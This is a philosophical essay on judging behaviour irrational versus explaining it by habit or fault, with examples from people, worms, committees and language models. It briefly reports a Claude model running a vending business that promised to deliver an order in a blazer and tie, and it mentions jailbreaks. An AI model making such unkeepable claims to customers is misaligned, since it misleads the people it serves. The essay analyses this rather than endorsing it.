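# When to call a system's behaviour irrational, and when a non-rational explanation is better

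## What calling behaviour irrational claims

Irrationality is the failure of a belief, choice or act to meet a standard of good reasoning or good choice. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and biologists all study it, and do not all mean the same thing by it. People call other people, animals, companies and AI systems irrational, usually when the behaviour makes no sense to them. But behaviour can look senseless without being irrational, because the observer may have missed a motive, or the behaviour may come from a habit or a fault that has little to do with reasoning.

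A man has a dentist's appointment at ten on a Saturday morning. At half past nine he drives to his office, which is closed. A neighbour who knows about the appointment finds this baffling.

Perhaps he had left his insurance card in his desk at the office and worked out that he had time to fetch it. Perhaps he judged that, all things considered, he should go straight to the dentist, but went to the office anyway because he wanted to tinker with a report. Or perhaps he was thinking about something else and drove his usual route to work.

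If he went for the card, his drive has a rational explanation, which cites the beliefs and aims that explain why the drive made sense to him. If he went against his own judgement, the drive was irrational, meaning that a standard of reasoning or choice applies to it and it fails that standard. If he was on autopilot, the best account is a non-rational explanation, which cites a cause that was not his reason for driving. Such causes include habits, office routines, random errors and accidents in the training of an AI system.

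The neighbour sees the same car take the same turning in every version, so the difference must lie in facts about the man. Ema Sullivan-Bissett's *Irrationality* (2025) sets out what acting against one's better judgement requires, using the example of Fred, a businessman who leaves his umbrella at home on a day when rain is forecast. Fred must leave it intentionally, having judged that taking it would be better, and he must still hold that judgement and be aware that he holds it. If he forgot the umbrella, or looked in the mirror and decided that its bright pink ruined his suit, he did not act against his judgement.

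The autopilot version has a close relative too. Komarine Romdenh-Romluc, in *Force of Habit*, describes setting off by bicycle one Saturday to meet a friend for a picnic, starting to daydream, and turning left towards work. She noticed, was annoyed, and turned back. Her annoyance is a useful clue, because a man who had gone to fetch his insurance card would have no reason to turn round. (Psychologists have stricter tests for habit, which involve making the result of a response worthless and seeing whether the response continues.)

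### The verdict and the cause

Calling a system's behaviour irrational means judging that it fails to meet a normative standard, a rule of logic, probability or choice. This judgement leaves open what caused the failure.

We can judge an answer irrational without knowing why people give it. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a woman called Linda. Sullivan-Bissett reports that 85 per cent judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This answer breaks a rule of probability, because two things cannot be more likely to be true together than either is alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes rival accounts of why people make such errors. On one, a fast, intuitive system makes mistakes that a slower, deliberate one is better at avoiding. On another, the mind approximates probabilities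 by drawing samples, since it lacks the capacity to calculate them exactly.

The philosopher Donald Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, went further and made it part of his account of irrationality that one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. He thought many common examples of irrationality have this form. His simplest example is a young man who badly wants well-turned calves and, because of this, comes to believe he has them. The wish gives him a reason to want the belief, which is pleasant to hold, but no reason to think it true. The belief is irrational and also has a non-rational explanation.

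The man who drives to the office against his own judgement is harder to describe, because he did have a reason for going. He wanted to work on the report, which gives his action a rational explanation of a sort, but the action is still irrational. On Davidson's analysis, the desire is first one consideration among others, and the man decides that it weighs less than the case for going to the dentist. The desire then leads him to set aside his own principle that he should do what he judges best overall. But wanting to work on a report is not a reason against that principle, so in this second role the desire is only a cause. Davidson says we need to explain why the man didn't go to the dentist, given that he had concluded it was the better choice.

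The readings of the Saturday drive are therefore not competing answers to a single question. "Irrational" evaluates the behaviour, while the other two labels describe kinds of explanation, and behaviour with either kind of explanation can still be irrational. Yet some causes do seem to rule out calling it irrational. Nobody calls a man irrational because a gust of wind blew his car into the office car park. We still need to say when a cause rules this out.

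Davidson calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason", which excludes the effects of blind forces. If a passing bird causes someone to believe that an aeroplane is flying past, the belief isn't irrational in his sense, because the bird has no content that could support or conflict with anything. A mental cause that is not a reason isn't enough to make something irrational either. Someone who hums a tune to bring back a forgotten name is using such a cause, and nobody would fault the result.

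The absent-minded driver is an intermediate case. John Broome, in *Rationality*, treats rationality as a property of minds, and an act as irrational only when the attitude behind it is. He requires that a person who intends an end, and believes that some means to it is needed and is up to him, should intend the means. The driver still intends to reach the dentist and still believes that he has to go straight on at the lights. If he also still intends, in the back of his mind, to go straight on, his attitudes are in order and he has only failed to carry out his intention. If that intention lapsed while he daydreamed, he has broken the requirement and is irrational, even though the habit is the same.

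We could also judge the routine instead of the act. Cognition and Culture's *Are routine actions rational?* asks whether people see routine actions only as successful or unsuccessful, or also as rational or irrational depending on whether the routine works often enough. Judging the driver by his routine seems sensible. A habit that gets him to work every weekday without thought may well be worth having, even if it occasionally sends him the wrong way on a Saturday.

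### Coherence and responding to reasons

The complaint against the man who ignored his own judgement is that his attitudes do not fit together. One can make it without knowing whether he really ought to have gone to the dentist. Another man might skip the appointment because he believes that teeth heal by themselves. His beliefs and intentions fit together, but the evidence is against his belief about teeth.

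The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) calls coherence among a person's attitudes structural rationality, and correct response to evidence and other reasons substantive rationality. Each can fail without the other. A baseball fan who honestly overrates the evidence that the Orioles will win today has a poorly supported belief, but the fan's attitudes don't conflict. A woman who intends to go to the supermarket, believes she must get on her bike to do so, and does not intend to get on her bike has incoherent attitudes, even though the trip is optional and none of the attitudes is wrong on its own.

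The two charges need different evidence. To show incoherence, an observer has to identify several of the person's attitudes correctly, and if he has misread one, the charge fails. Davidson thought that observers cannot identify anyone's attitudes in the first place without assuming a good deal of rationality. To show a failure to respond to reasons, the observer has to know what information the person had.

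Incoherence also does not show which attitude is at fault. The driver could become coherent by going to the dentist or by giving up the judgement that he should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers object to treating these options alike, since dropping a judgement merely because one does not intend to act on it looks less rational than acting on it. Not every inconsistency is a fault, either. An author may believe each claim in her book and also believe that the book contains mistakes. Those beliefs cannot all be true, but it is hard to say that she ought to change any of them.

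Philosophers disagree about whether coherence and responsiveness to reasons are both forms of rationality. Broome says that only coherence is. He imagines a guest in a burning hotel who can escape only by jumping from the window, but who has no idea that there is a fire. The facts require the guest to jump, but given what he believes, it would be odd to call him rational for intending to jump. The usual reply is that rationality concerns only the reasons a person's evidence makes available to him, and the guest has no evidence of fire. This reply deals with the hotel case, but it does not make coherence a kind of responsiveness to reasons. Daniel Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue in *Which Reasons?* that no choice of reasons will do that.

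Other philosophers treat responding to reasons as basic and coherence as its by-product. According to *Fitting Things Together* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they do so partly because it has been hard to explain why coherence should matter in itself. Someone judging behaviour can leave this dispute open, provided they say whether they are alleging incoherence or a failure to respond to reasons.

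Anyone who calls behaviour irrational should say whether they are judging the act or the agent. Broome borrows the case of Huck Finn, who believes he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, and does not intend to. Huck therefore breaks a requirement of rationality, but he may still be more rational overall than if he had met it, because handing Jim over might conflict with his deeper moral beliefs.

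### Process, consistency and fitness

Coherence and responsiveness both concern minds, but economists and biologists often call behaviour rational without making any claim about a mind. In 2006 the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished the main uses of the term. In philosophy and psychology, rationality is mostly about process, so a belief or an act is rational if the agent arrived at it by sound reasoning. In economics, choices are rational if they are consistent, as though the chooser were maximising some single quantity, however the chooser arrived at them. In biology the measure is fitness, and behaviour is rational if it tends to spread the animal's genes in the conditions under which its ancestors evolved.

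An act can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. A couple think hard about whether they want children, decide they do not, and use contraception. Their reasoning may be excellent and their choices entirely consistent, but they are doing badly by the measure of fitness. A newborn animal that sucks at whatever touches its lips does well by fitness but has not reasoned about anything.

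The economists' sense rests on consistency conditions, which are requirements on a set of choices taken together. Transitivity is the best known. If a woman prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to cherries, transitivity requires her to prefer the apple to the cherries. If she prefers the cherries to the apple, no ranking from best to worst can fit all three preferences, though none of them is odd on its own. No assignment of values u can fit them either, because u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cherries) > u(apple) would make the apple's value greater than itself.

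The money pump is a traditional way to show the problem. The woman starts with the apple and pays a trader a penny to swap it for the cherries, which she prefers. She pays another penny to swap the cherries for the banana, and a third to swap the banana for the apple. She ends up with the apple again, three pence poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers think the loss only exposes the fault and does not explain it. The woman is very unlikely to meet a trader who knows her preferences that well, and her preferences would be just as circular if she never did.

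Transitivity applies to sets of choices, so one drive to the office cannot violate it. An economist would need to see what else the man chooses. Even a violation does not settle whether the behaviour was bad for the chooser. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Nathan Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) comments on work by Kacelnik and two colleagues, which showed that economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour. For example, an animal that always prefers worthless food to nourishing food is consistent, but it starves. An animal whose preferences among three equally good foods are circular may lose nothing.

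### What hangs on the label

How the neighbour should help depends on which account of the drive is right. Argument can help when the man's attitudes conflict. Broome describes someone who intends to visit Venice and believes that he must buy a ticket to get there, but has not formed the intention to buy one. He can reason his way to the missing intention by stating the first intention and the belief to himself in order. The same kind of reasoning might help the man who would rather tinker with his report, though Broome acknowledges that people may need a difficult act of will to do what they believe they ought to do.

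The man who thinks that teeth heal by themselves needs teaching. Arguing with the absent-minded driver is pointless because he already agrees with everything the neighbour would say, so a note on the dashboard would do more good. If a software fault in the car's navigation system sent him to the office, someone should repair the software. If he went there to fetch his insurance card, he doesn't need help.

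## Which systems can be irrational at all

A thermostat with a stuck switch will heat an empty house to thirty degrees and keep going. This wastes gas and defeats the thermostat's purpose, but the thermostat is broken, not irrational. A man who kept his empty house at thirty degrees while complaining about the gas bill might well be irrational, so he must have something the thermostat lacks.

Philosophers have given several accounts of what makes a system capable of irrationality. On the most permissive, a system can be irrational if we can usefully predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. A stricter account requires the system to act for reasons, and the strictest requires it to be able to recognise and correct its own failures. On all of these accounts a person can be irrational and a thermostat can't, but they differ on simple animals, committees and chatbots.

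### Prediction by beliefs and goals

The permissive account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances we can take to predict what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from its material make-up and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume it will do what its maker meant it to, as when we expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. We take the intentional stance when we ascribe beliefs and goals to it and work out what it would make sense to do given those. A neighbour takes the intentional stance when she expects a man with toothache to drive to the dentist, which she could hardly predict from the state of his neurons.

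Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance, which predicts behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals, works well enough on it. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, require these predictions to be efficient, accurate and robust, and better than those a physical or functional description gives. Wilson, the volleyball with a painted face that a castaway called Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*, is their example of a system that fails this test. The ball does nothing unless a force acts on it, so the physical stance predicts all its behaviour. Keeling and Street imagine that Chuck's brother joins him on the island and that each man separately predicts the ball's behaviour from the thoughts he believes it has. Nothing the ball does could show either man that he is wrong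 about its thoughts, so there is no reason to expect their predictions to agree.

Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires works slightly better for a thermostat than for Wilson. If we say that the thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it at twenty degrees, we can correctly predict that the heating will come on. But we can predict this more simply by saying that the thermostat closes a circuit below twenty degrees. If the switch sticks and the house overheats, we could say that the thermostat now wants a hot house, but that would not help the owner work out which part to replace.

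This condition may depend too much on the observer. If biologists learned to predict an animal perfectly from its neurons, the animal would seem to lose its goals without having changed. Dennett replies that the patterns are real whether or not anyone uses them, because a pattern exists wherever some description of the data is more efficient than a complete physical one. That helps with the animal, but by this measure alone the thermostat's "beliefs" would be real too. Comparing the intentional stance with the design stance excludes the thermostat, but it is not obvious how much better the intentional stance has to be.

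### Acting for reasons and noticing mistakes

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether chatbots really converse with us or produce text mechanically, like a parrot or a printer. He focuses on the reasons people have for what they say. They ask a question, for example, because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it. A printer has no such reason for what it prints. If a system must have reasons to be irrational, a page of contradictions would be evidence of irrationality in whoever wrote it, but not in the printer.

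Responding to a reason has to be more than reacting to a stimulus, since even a thermostat reacts to cold. One sign that a system is responding to a reason is that its behaviour changes when the supposed reason goes away. A man driving to his office to fetch his insurance card will turn round if he finds it in his wallet. A thermostat has one fixed link between temperature and switch, so no other information would change how it reacts to a cold room.

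Davidson set a stricter condition than Dennett, holding that a creature cannot have beliefs unless it understands that a belief can be false. Someone believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. On Davidson's analysis, his surprise involves noticing that his belief was false. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could notice this, which excludes infants and dogs. He discussed Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak and stands barking at it after the cat has swerved up a maple. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, and would predict from this that it will stay there barking. Dennett would credit the dog with that belief because doing so predicts its behaviour, but Davidson would not, because the dog has no language.

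One objection to the strict condition is that a man too deluded to see his mistake looks more irrational than one who can see it. Davidson can answer that the condition requires only a general grasp of error, which the deluded man still has and uses on other subjects. This answer seems right for adults, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny that the dog made a mistake. Still, one can accept that the dog was mistaken and hesitate to call it irrational.

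### The revealed-preference test

Economists can test a set of purchases without answering these questions. They check whether someone maximising a single quantity, which they call utility, could have made those purchases.

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and oranges. On Monday an apple costs £1 and an orange £2, and she buys one apple and two oranges for £5. Two apples and one orange would have cost her only £4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, so an apple costs £2 and an orange £1. She buys two apples and one orange, again for £5, though Monday's bundle would have cost £4.

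Each time, the bundle she turned down was the cheaper one. On Monday she could have bought (2,1) and spent the remaining pound on a third apple, but she preferred (1,2), or at least liked it as much. If more fruit is always better, this gives

u(1,2) ≥ u(3,1) > u(2,1).

On Tuesday she could have bought (1,2) and a third orange, so the same reasoning gives

u(2,1) ≥ u(1,3) > u(1,2).

No utility function u satisfies both lines. A shopper who bought (3,1) on Monday and (1,3) on Tuesday would pass, because on each day the other bundle would have cost £7, more than she spent. The full test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, also detects contradictions across longer chains of choices.

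Failing the test shows that the shopper was not maximising one fixed utility function in which more is better. Her tastes may have changed overnight, or she may have had no use for a third apple. Passing shows even less about her mind, since a machine with no preferences can also pass. If the machine always spends half its money on each fruit, buying fractions of a fruit where necessary, it will pass at any prices, because its purchases maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of oranges.

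### What the worm's choices show

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a microscopic roundworm with 302 neurons, and biologists have given it both kinds of test. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, held single worms at the border between two streams of liquid, leaving the head free to swing from one to the other. One stream carried bacteria on which worms grow fast, and the other carried bacteria of medium quality. The worm swallows by contracting its throat, and the researchers treated these contractions as the money it spends on food. Doubling the density of bacteria doubled the food per contraction, which halved the food's price.

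The worms used a larger share of their contractions on the better food when it was concentrated, and most of their contractions on the poorer food when the better one was dilute enough. Worms that had already lived with both foods favoured the better one more strongly. Across seven combinations of food concentrations, the worms' average choices never violated the axiom.

This is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds. Katzen and colleagues calculated that worms choosing at random would pass the seven-price test 87 per cent of the time. They therefore used their data to predict how worms would do on a harder set of eleven, which random choosers pass only 6 per cent of the time, and put the chance of a pass at 98 per cent or more. But no worm made those eleven choices. Each worm faced a single pair of prices for twelve minutes, so none could contradict itself. A worm that ignored the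 food and made half its contractions in each stream would also pass, like the fruit-buying machine. The worms' choices did shift with price and experience, which I think is better evidence of something like valuing.

Other worms have made inconsistent choices. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with different attractants at the edges and counted where they went. They compared 28 options in pairs, mostly smells and salts at various strengths. The worms typically chose the option that was more attractive on its own. But at certain doses they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole, which violates transitivity. Such cycles were rare, making up about 3 per cent of the 243 sets of three different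 chemicals that the researchers could classify with confidence.

Most of the cause of this circle is known. Worms normally approach trimethylthiazole, but they avoid it when there is a moderate amount of diacetyl in the background. Background trimethylthiazole has no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl. Both smells act on a pair of sensory neurons called AWA. Normally AWA produces an attraction to trimethylthiazole that outweighs a weak repulsion produced by other neurons. Diacetyl reduces AWA's response to trimethylthiazole, and in the proposed model AWA then switches to promoting repulsion. Genetic evidence supports this. Worms without working AWA neurons avoided trimethylthiazole even without diacetyl, and worms lacking AWA's diacetyl receptor still approached trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was present.

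The worms may have a good reason that the researchers missed. Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, tested one such possibility in a related case, where adding a third smell, butanone, could reverse worms' preference between benzaldehyde and another smell. Avoiding benzaldehyde mixed with butanone would be sensible if the mixture signalled something harmful in the wild. But worms found the mixture more attractive than benzaldehyde alone, so the researchers concluded that the reversal was "a 'bug', not a 'feature'". They also found that worms mostly chose consistently, and that the failures came when the added smell also activated the neurons that detected one of the original smells but not those that detected the other.

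Whether any of this makes the worm irrational depends on the entry condition. Attributing goals to the worm predicts a fair amount of its feeding, so it has some claim to pass Dennett's test. But goals do not predict its circular preferences among odours, while an account of AWA predicts even what removing a receptor will do. In that respect the worm is like a thermostat with a faulty switch. It responds more flexibly than a thermostat, since its food preferences depend on what it has eaten before. But Katzen and colleagues point out that consistent choice neither requires nor establishes reasoning, and none of these experiments shows a worm noticing that its choices are circular. Iwanir and colleagues can call those choices irrational in the economists' sense, one of those that Kacelnik distinguished, but their results do not show that the worm ignores its own judgement, as a man can.

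### A group or its members

Iwanir and colleagues had to rule out another explanation, because they were counting crowds. A group can have circular preferences when none of its members does. Suppose three committee members rank three plans:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bob | B | C | A |
| Cat | C | A | B |

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat vote on options A, B and C, two at a time. Ann and Cat prefer A to B, Ann and Bob prefer B to C, and Bob and Cat prefer C to A. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular.

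If different worms had different fixed rankings, the same thing could have happened in the dish. So the researchers took the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl and gave them the choice again. Worms with a fixed preference for trimethylthiazole should have chosen it again, but these worms significantly preferred diacetyl. Katzen and colleagues found consistent choices in an average over many worms, so the individual worms in their study may still have been inconsistent.

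When the majority's votes go in a circle, calling Ann irrational would be a mistake. Keeling and Street's analysis of a Dungeons & Dragons game is useful for considering whether the committee itself could be irrational. Two players, Roberta and Callum, play a ruthless queen and a rambling bard. An observer could predict the game by ascribing minds to both players and both characters. But ascribing minds to the players is enough, because their beliefs about their characters explain what the characters do. Those beliefs also explain what happens when someone breaks off to argue about the rules.

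By the same reasoning, it is worth attributing beliefs and goals to a group only when they predict something that its members' beliefs and goals do not predict as well. They may add little for three people in a room, but they add a lot for an airline, because a rival can predict that it will match a fare cut without knowing anyone who works there, though established routines explain some of what organisations do. A committee can meet Davidson's condition in a way, if its secretary points out the circle and the members change how they vote. A supermarket's customers cannot, because they make no shared decision that anyone could correct, even if their combined purchases fail the revealed-preference test.

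### What AI researchers mean by a rational agent

AI research has mostly not set a condition that a system must meet before it can be called irrational. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, find no unified definition of a rational agent in the field. A standard textbook account, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best expected outcome, whether or not it does so by correct reasoning. The term "agent" is also broad. In AI it commonly covers any software that takes observations from an environment and acts on it in a closed loop, including the program in a digital thermostat.

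Russell also distinguished several goals that a designer might have, which a chess program playing against the clock can illustrate. A perfectly rational program always makes the move with the highest expected utility. A calculatively rational program would eventually find that move, but possibly after its time had run out. A program with bounded rationality takes the first move that is good enough. A program with bounded optimality does at least as well as any other could with the same computing resources. If such a program makes a poor move, that may not be a failure, because no program could have done better on that machine.

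These definitions suit an engineer who has chosen the goal and wants to know how well the system serves it. They are harder to apply to language models, which developers first train to predict text. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that these models appear irrational because researchers evaluate them against goals other than the ones they were trained for. A model that gives the popular wrong answer about Linda the bank teller may be predicting human text very well. The answer breaks the rules of probability, but it is not clear that this makes the model irrational.

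### The model, the character or the product

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a Claude model that was in charge of a vending-machine business. It promised to bring a customer's order itself, and said that it had on a navy blazer and a red tie. The paper separates three things we might be judging. The language model is a network that predicts text. The Assistant is the character whose lines the network predicts in a conversation. The AI assistant is the whole system that a company deploys.

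A character that believes it is a computer program and also promises to turn up in a blazer has inconsistent attitudes. The model producing the character may not have made a comparable error. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model draws on the characters in its training text, most of whom are human, and a human character could plausibly promise to wear a blazer. The customer can still reasonably call it a fault that the product made a promise it cannot keep, without deciding whether anything had a belief.

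Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, warn against ascribing beliefs or goals to the model. They treat it as a simulator that can produce many characters and has no aims of its own. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it and then asks what it was. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The charge of inconsistency fails because the chatbot never had an object in mind for the new answer to conflict with.

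Whether a system can be irrational depends on how it is built. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could write the name of an object in a hidden monologue at the start of a guessing game. If it wrote "teapot" there and later announced that the answer was "lawnmower", there would be some basis for calling it irrational. On his web page *Large Language Models*, Shanahan allows that changes to these systems could gradually justify speaking more literally of their beliefs.

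Interpretationists are more willing to talk this way. Keeling and Street, who cite Goldstein and Lederman's interpretationist guide to what ChatGPT wants, argue that the character users talk to plausibly has beliefs and goals. Users predict whether it will refuse a request by considering its aims, and they can learn from its reply that they were wrong. Two users who started with the same hypothesis would revise it in the same way, which Chuck and his brother could not do with the volleyball. Keeling and Street also deny that the model is a hidden player like Roberta, because a trained model still behaves much like a plain text predictor outside conversations, and several models may supply the lines of one character. Their argument depends on interpretationism, and they accept that a bare instruction such as "You are a pirate" may produce a character so thin that we need not attribute a mind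 to it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that users project a lasting character onto the conversation. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only the text connecting them. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the conversation, so it can survive a change of machine.

Other philosophers look for beliefs inside the network. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine language models' internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that the models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. If they are right, the model could be a candidate for irrationality. Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is any agency beyond the Assistant. The model might be an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own purposes, or it might be more like an operating system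 running a simulation. If it is an alien actor, behaviour that is senseless for the Assistant might make sense given the model's purposes.

We can judge a chatbot's behaviour without settling all this, but where we draw the system's boundary determines which outputs have to agree. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties each "quasi-agent", with its quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, to the memory thread of a conversation. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around a single running instance, the model or the persona. Suppose a chatbot tells one customer that a ticket is refundable and tells another, in a separate conversation, that it is not. If each thread has its own quasi-agent, neither quasi-agent has contradicted itself, though the airline that deployed the chatbot still has a defective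 product.

The character may change even within one conversation. Keeling and Street suggest that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, may replace one character with another, whereas slower drift is more like a person changing over the years. If so, a refusal before the jailbreak and compliance after it need not make either character inconsistent. But any contradiction could be attributed to a new character, so an observer who offers this explanation needs evidence of the replacement other than the contradiction itself, such as the jailbreak prompt or a lasting change in how the chatbot handles unrelated requests.

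## How far an interpreter must presume rationality

When a chatbot contradicts itself, an observer can always avoid calling it irrational by supposing that a new character has taken over. Observers of people can similarly translate a person's words differently, or attribute to them an odd belief that makes their remarks consistent. The principle of charity is the rule that an interpreter should avoid reading others as irrational. Philosophers have proposed versions that differ greatly in strength, and if the strongest were right, nobody could ever correctly call anyone irrational.

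### Davidson's argument

Davidson thought that charity was more than a sensible bet. In a passage that *A New Approach to Charity* quotes, he wrote that it is "not an option" but a condition of having a workable theory of what someone means. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief, desire or intention is the one it is because of its place in a pattern of other attitudes, together with its causes in the world.
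2. The pattern is largely a rational one.
3. So if someone's supposed attitudes departed far enough from the pattern, he would not have those attitudes.
4. Irrationality is a conflict among attitudes that someone does have.
5. So nobody can be irrational through and through, because he would have no attitudes left to conflict.

One of Davidson's examples is the belief that it is about to rain. Someone who holds it and wants to stay dry will tend to pick up an umbrella. If a woman says that it is about to rain, wants to stay dry, and leaves her umbrella by the door, we would say that she forgot it. But if she also hangs her washing outside, waters the garden and bets her neighbour ten pounds that the afternoon will be dry, we would doubt that she believes it is about to rain, rather than conclude that she believes it and is being extremely irrational. We would wonder whether she was joking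 or had misunderstood the word "rain".

Beliefs also depend on one another. Davidson says we cannot sensibly credit someone with the thought that a piece of ice is melting unless he has many true beliefs about ice, for instance that it is cold and solid and has something to do with water. He can be wrong about any one of these, but if he is wrong about all of them, it is unclear whether he is thinking about ice.

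An interpreter who starts from nothing has a further problem, because speech is evidence of belief only if we know what the words mean. If a man says "It's raining" under a clear sky, either he falsely believes that it is raining or he means something else, and we can't tell which from the remark alone. Davidson compares this to having more unknowns than equations. He says we cope by first assuming that the speaker is much like us, then revising that assumption as we gather more evidence.

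This leaves plenty of room for error. Davidson once walked into the attached house next door, thinking it was his own. His neighbour's wife was there, which was not unusual, and he thought it exceptionally kind of her to offer him a drink in his own house. He noticed that the furniture had moved, as it did from time to time, and that much of it was new. He slowly realised that the room was a mirror image of his own. He counts himself as having been inconsistent, because he had clung to a hypothesis for longer than his own standards of reasoning allowed. But it is easy to say what he believed, because he was right about nearly everything else, including what a house was and whose wife was pouring the drink.

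Davidson limits how much inconsistency an interpreter can attribute to someone. He thinks a person can believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not bald, provided he keeps the two beliefs apart. But nobody can believe the plain contradiction that he is both bald and not bald, so an interpreter who attributes that belief to anyone has made a mistake. To explain how the two beliefs stay apart, Davidson supposes that a mind has partly independent divisions, each more consistent than the whole. He admits that this is in tension with the principle of charity, since the purpose of the divisions is to let inconsistent beliefs coexist.

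Davidson argues that nobody can wholly opt out of the basic norms of rationality, such as consistency, because a creature that did not mostly conform to them would have no attitudes, such as beliefs or desires. On this view, whether people are in general rational is not an empirical question. Davidson doesn't list the basic norms, and says that no such list exists.

The argument therefore rules out wholesale irrationality, but any particular belief or act can still be irrational. An interpreter can call a man irrational for driving to his office against his own judgement, because the rest of his attitudes provide the rational background that this description requires.

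The argument also moves from how we find out what people believe to what belief is. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* points out that Davidson always argues from the position of a radical interpreter, who starts without knowing the speaker's language or beliefs, and it questions how much such arguments prove. A codebreaker has to assume that an intercepted message makes sense in order to begin, but her assumption does not make it so. Davidson could reply that the cases differ because a belief has no content apart from its causes and its place in the pattern. But that reply only repeats the opening premise, so anyone who thinks that something else gives a belief its content can resist the conclusion.

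### Translation and intelligible error

W. V. Quine, on whose work Davidson built, proposed charity as a rule for translators. On his test, a linguist identifies a foreign people's word for "not" by finding an expression that turns short sentences they accept into sentences they reject, and vice versa. She identifies their word for "and" by finding one that joins two short sentences into a compound they accept exactly when they accept both.

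Now a colleague reports that these people accept a sentence of the form "p and not p". The test for "and" implies that they accept both p and not-p, and the test for "not" implies that anyone who accepts p rejects not-p. So they would both accept and reject not-p, and Quine concluded that the colleague had mistranslated something.

We follow the same rule with speakers of our own language. When someone answers a question with "Yes and no", we assume that he takes the question in two senses. Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues (2024), in *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation*, give the example of a person who says that Napoleon betrayed his fellow animals. A listener who knows *Animal Farm* will think of Orwell's pig, not the French emperor. Quine bases his maxim on likelihood, because past a certain point a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker. This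 is a weaker reason for charity than Davidson's, since it allows that the speaker may sometimes be silly.

An interpreter can also try too hard to make a speaker's statements come out true. Suppose a visitor points at a realistic wax apple and says something the interpreter has so far translated as "That's an apple". She could make his statement true by deciding that his word covers wax apples too, but it is better to keep the translation and accept that he is wrong, because she would have made the same mistake herself.

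The principle of humanity suits this case. MDWiki's *Principle of humanity* credits the philosopher Richard Grandy with naming it in 1973. An interpreter should assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected in some way to one another and to reality, and should ascribe to him the attitudes she thinks she would have in his circumstances. She then looks for beliefs that make sense for someone in his position, whether or not they are true. For example, people who had only ever watched the sun rise and set could reasonably think that it went round the earth.

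How generously an interpreter judges someone's beliefs depends on what she counts as his circumstances. If she imagines herself in his position but with her own education, much of what he believes will look foolish, but hardly anything will if she also imagines having his upbringing and all his other beliefs.

### Five strengths of charity

Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, sorted the rules that go by this name from the mildest to the most severe:

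1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give the reading on which they are irrational a head start.
3. Do not judge them irrational without good evidence of what they are doing instead of following the normative standard.
4. Read them as irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never read them as irrational.

An interpreter can apply any of these rules to translation, inference or choice, and might apply a stricter rule to one than to another. Thagard and Nisbett defend the middle rule. They consider the two milder ones too weak to help, because someone could follow both and still be quite quick to call people irrational.

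An experiment by Kahneman and Tversky shows how the middle rule works. They asked people about two hospitals, one averaging 15 births a day and the other 45. If boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 15 per cent of days at the small hospital and about 7 per cent of days at the large one. But people thought that an unusual proportion of boys was no more likely at the small hospital.

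The wrong answer alone shows that people broke a rule of probability, or perhaps that they misread the question. To explain how people reached it, Thagard and Nisbett argue that those without statistical training use simpler methods, which work for many problems but fail for this sort. They add that training improves people's statistical reasoning about everyday problems. We would expect this improvement if people had lacked the rule, but it would be harder to explain if they had only misread the questions.

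The middle rule requires a cause as evidence of irrationality, even though calling an answer irrational leaves open what caused the failure. An observer who can say what procedure produced an answer has a real alternative to the hypothesis that he has misunderstood the person, which he lacks if he can only say that the answer was silly. The middle rule therefore requires a different kind of evidence from the demand for overwhelming evidence, not just less of it. A small amount of evidence about how people reason might satisfy it, but a thousand unexplained wrong answers would not.

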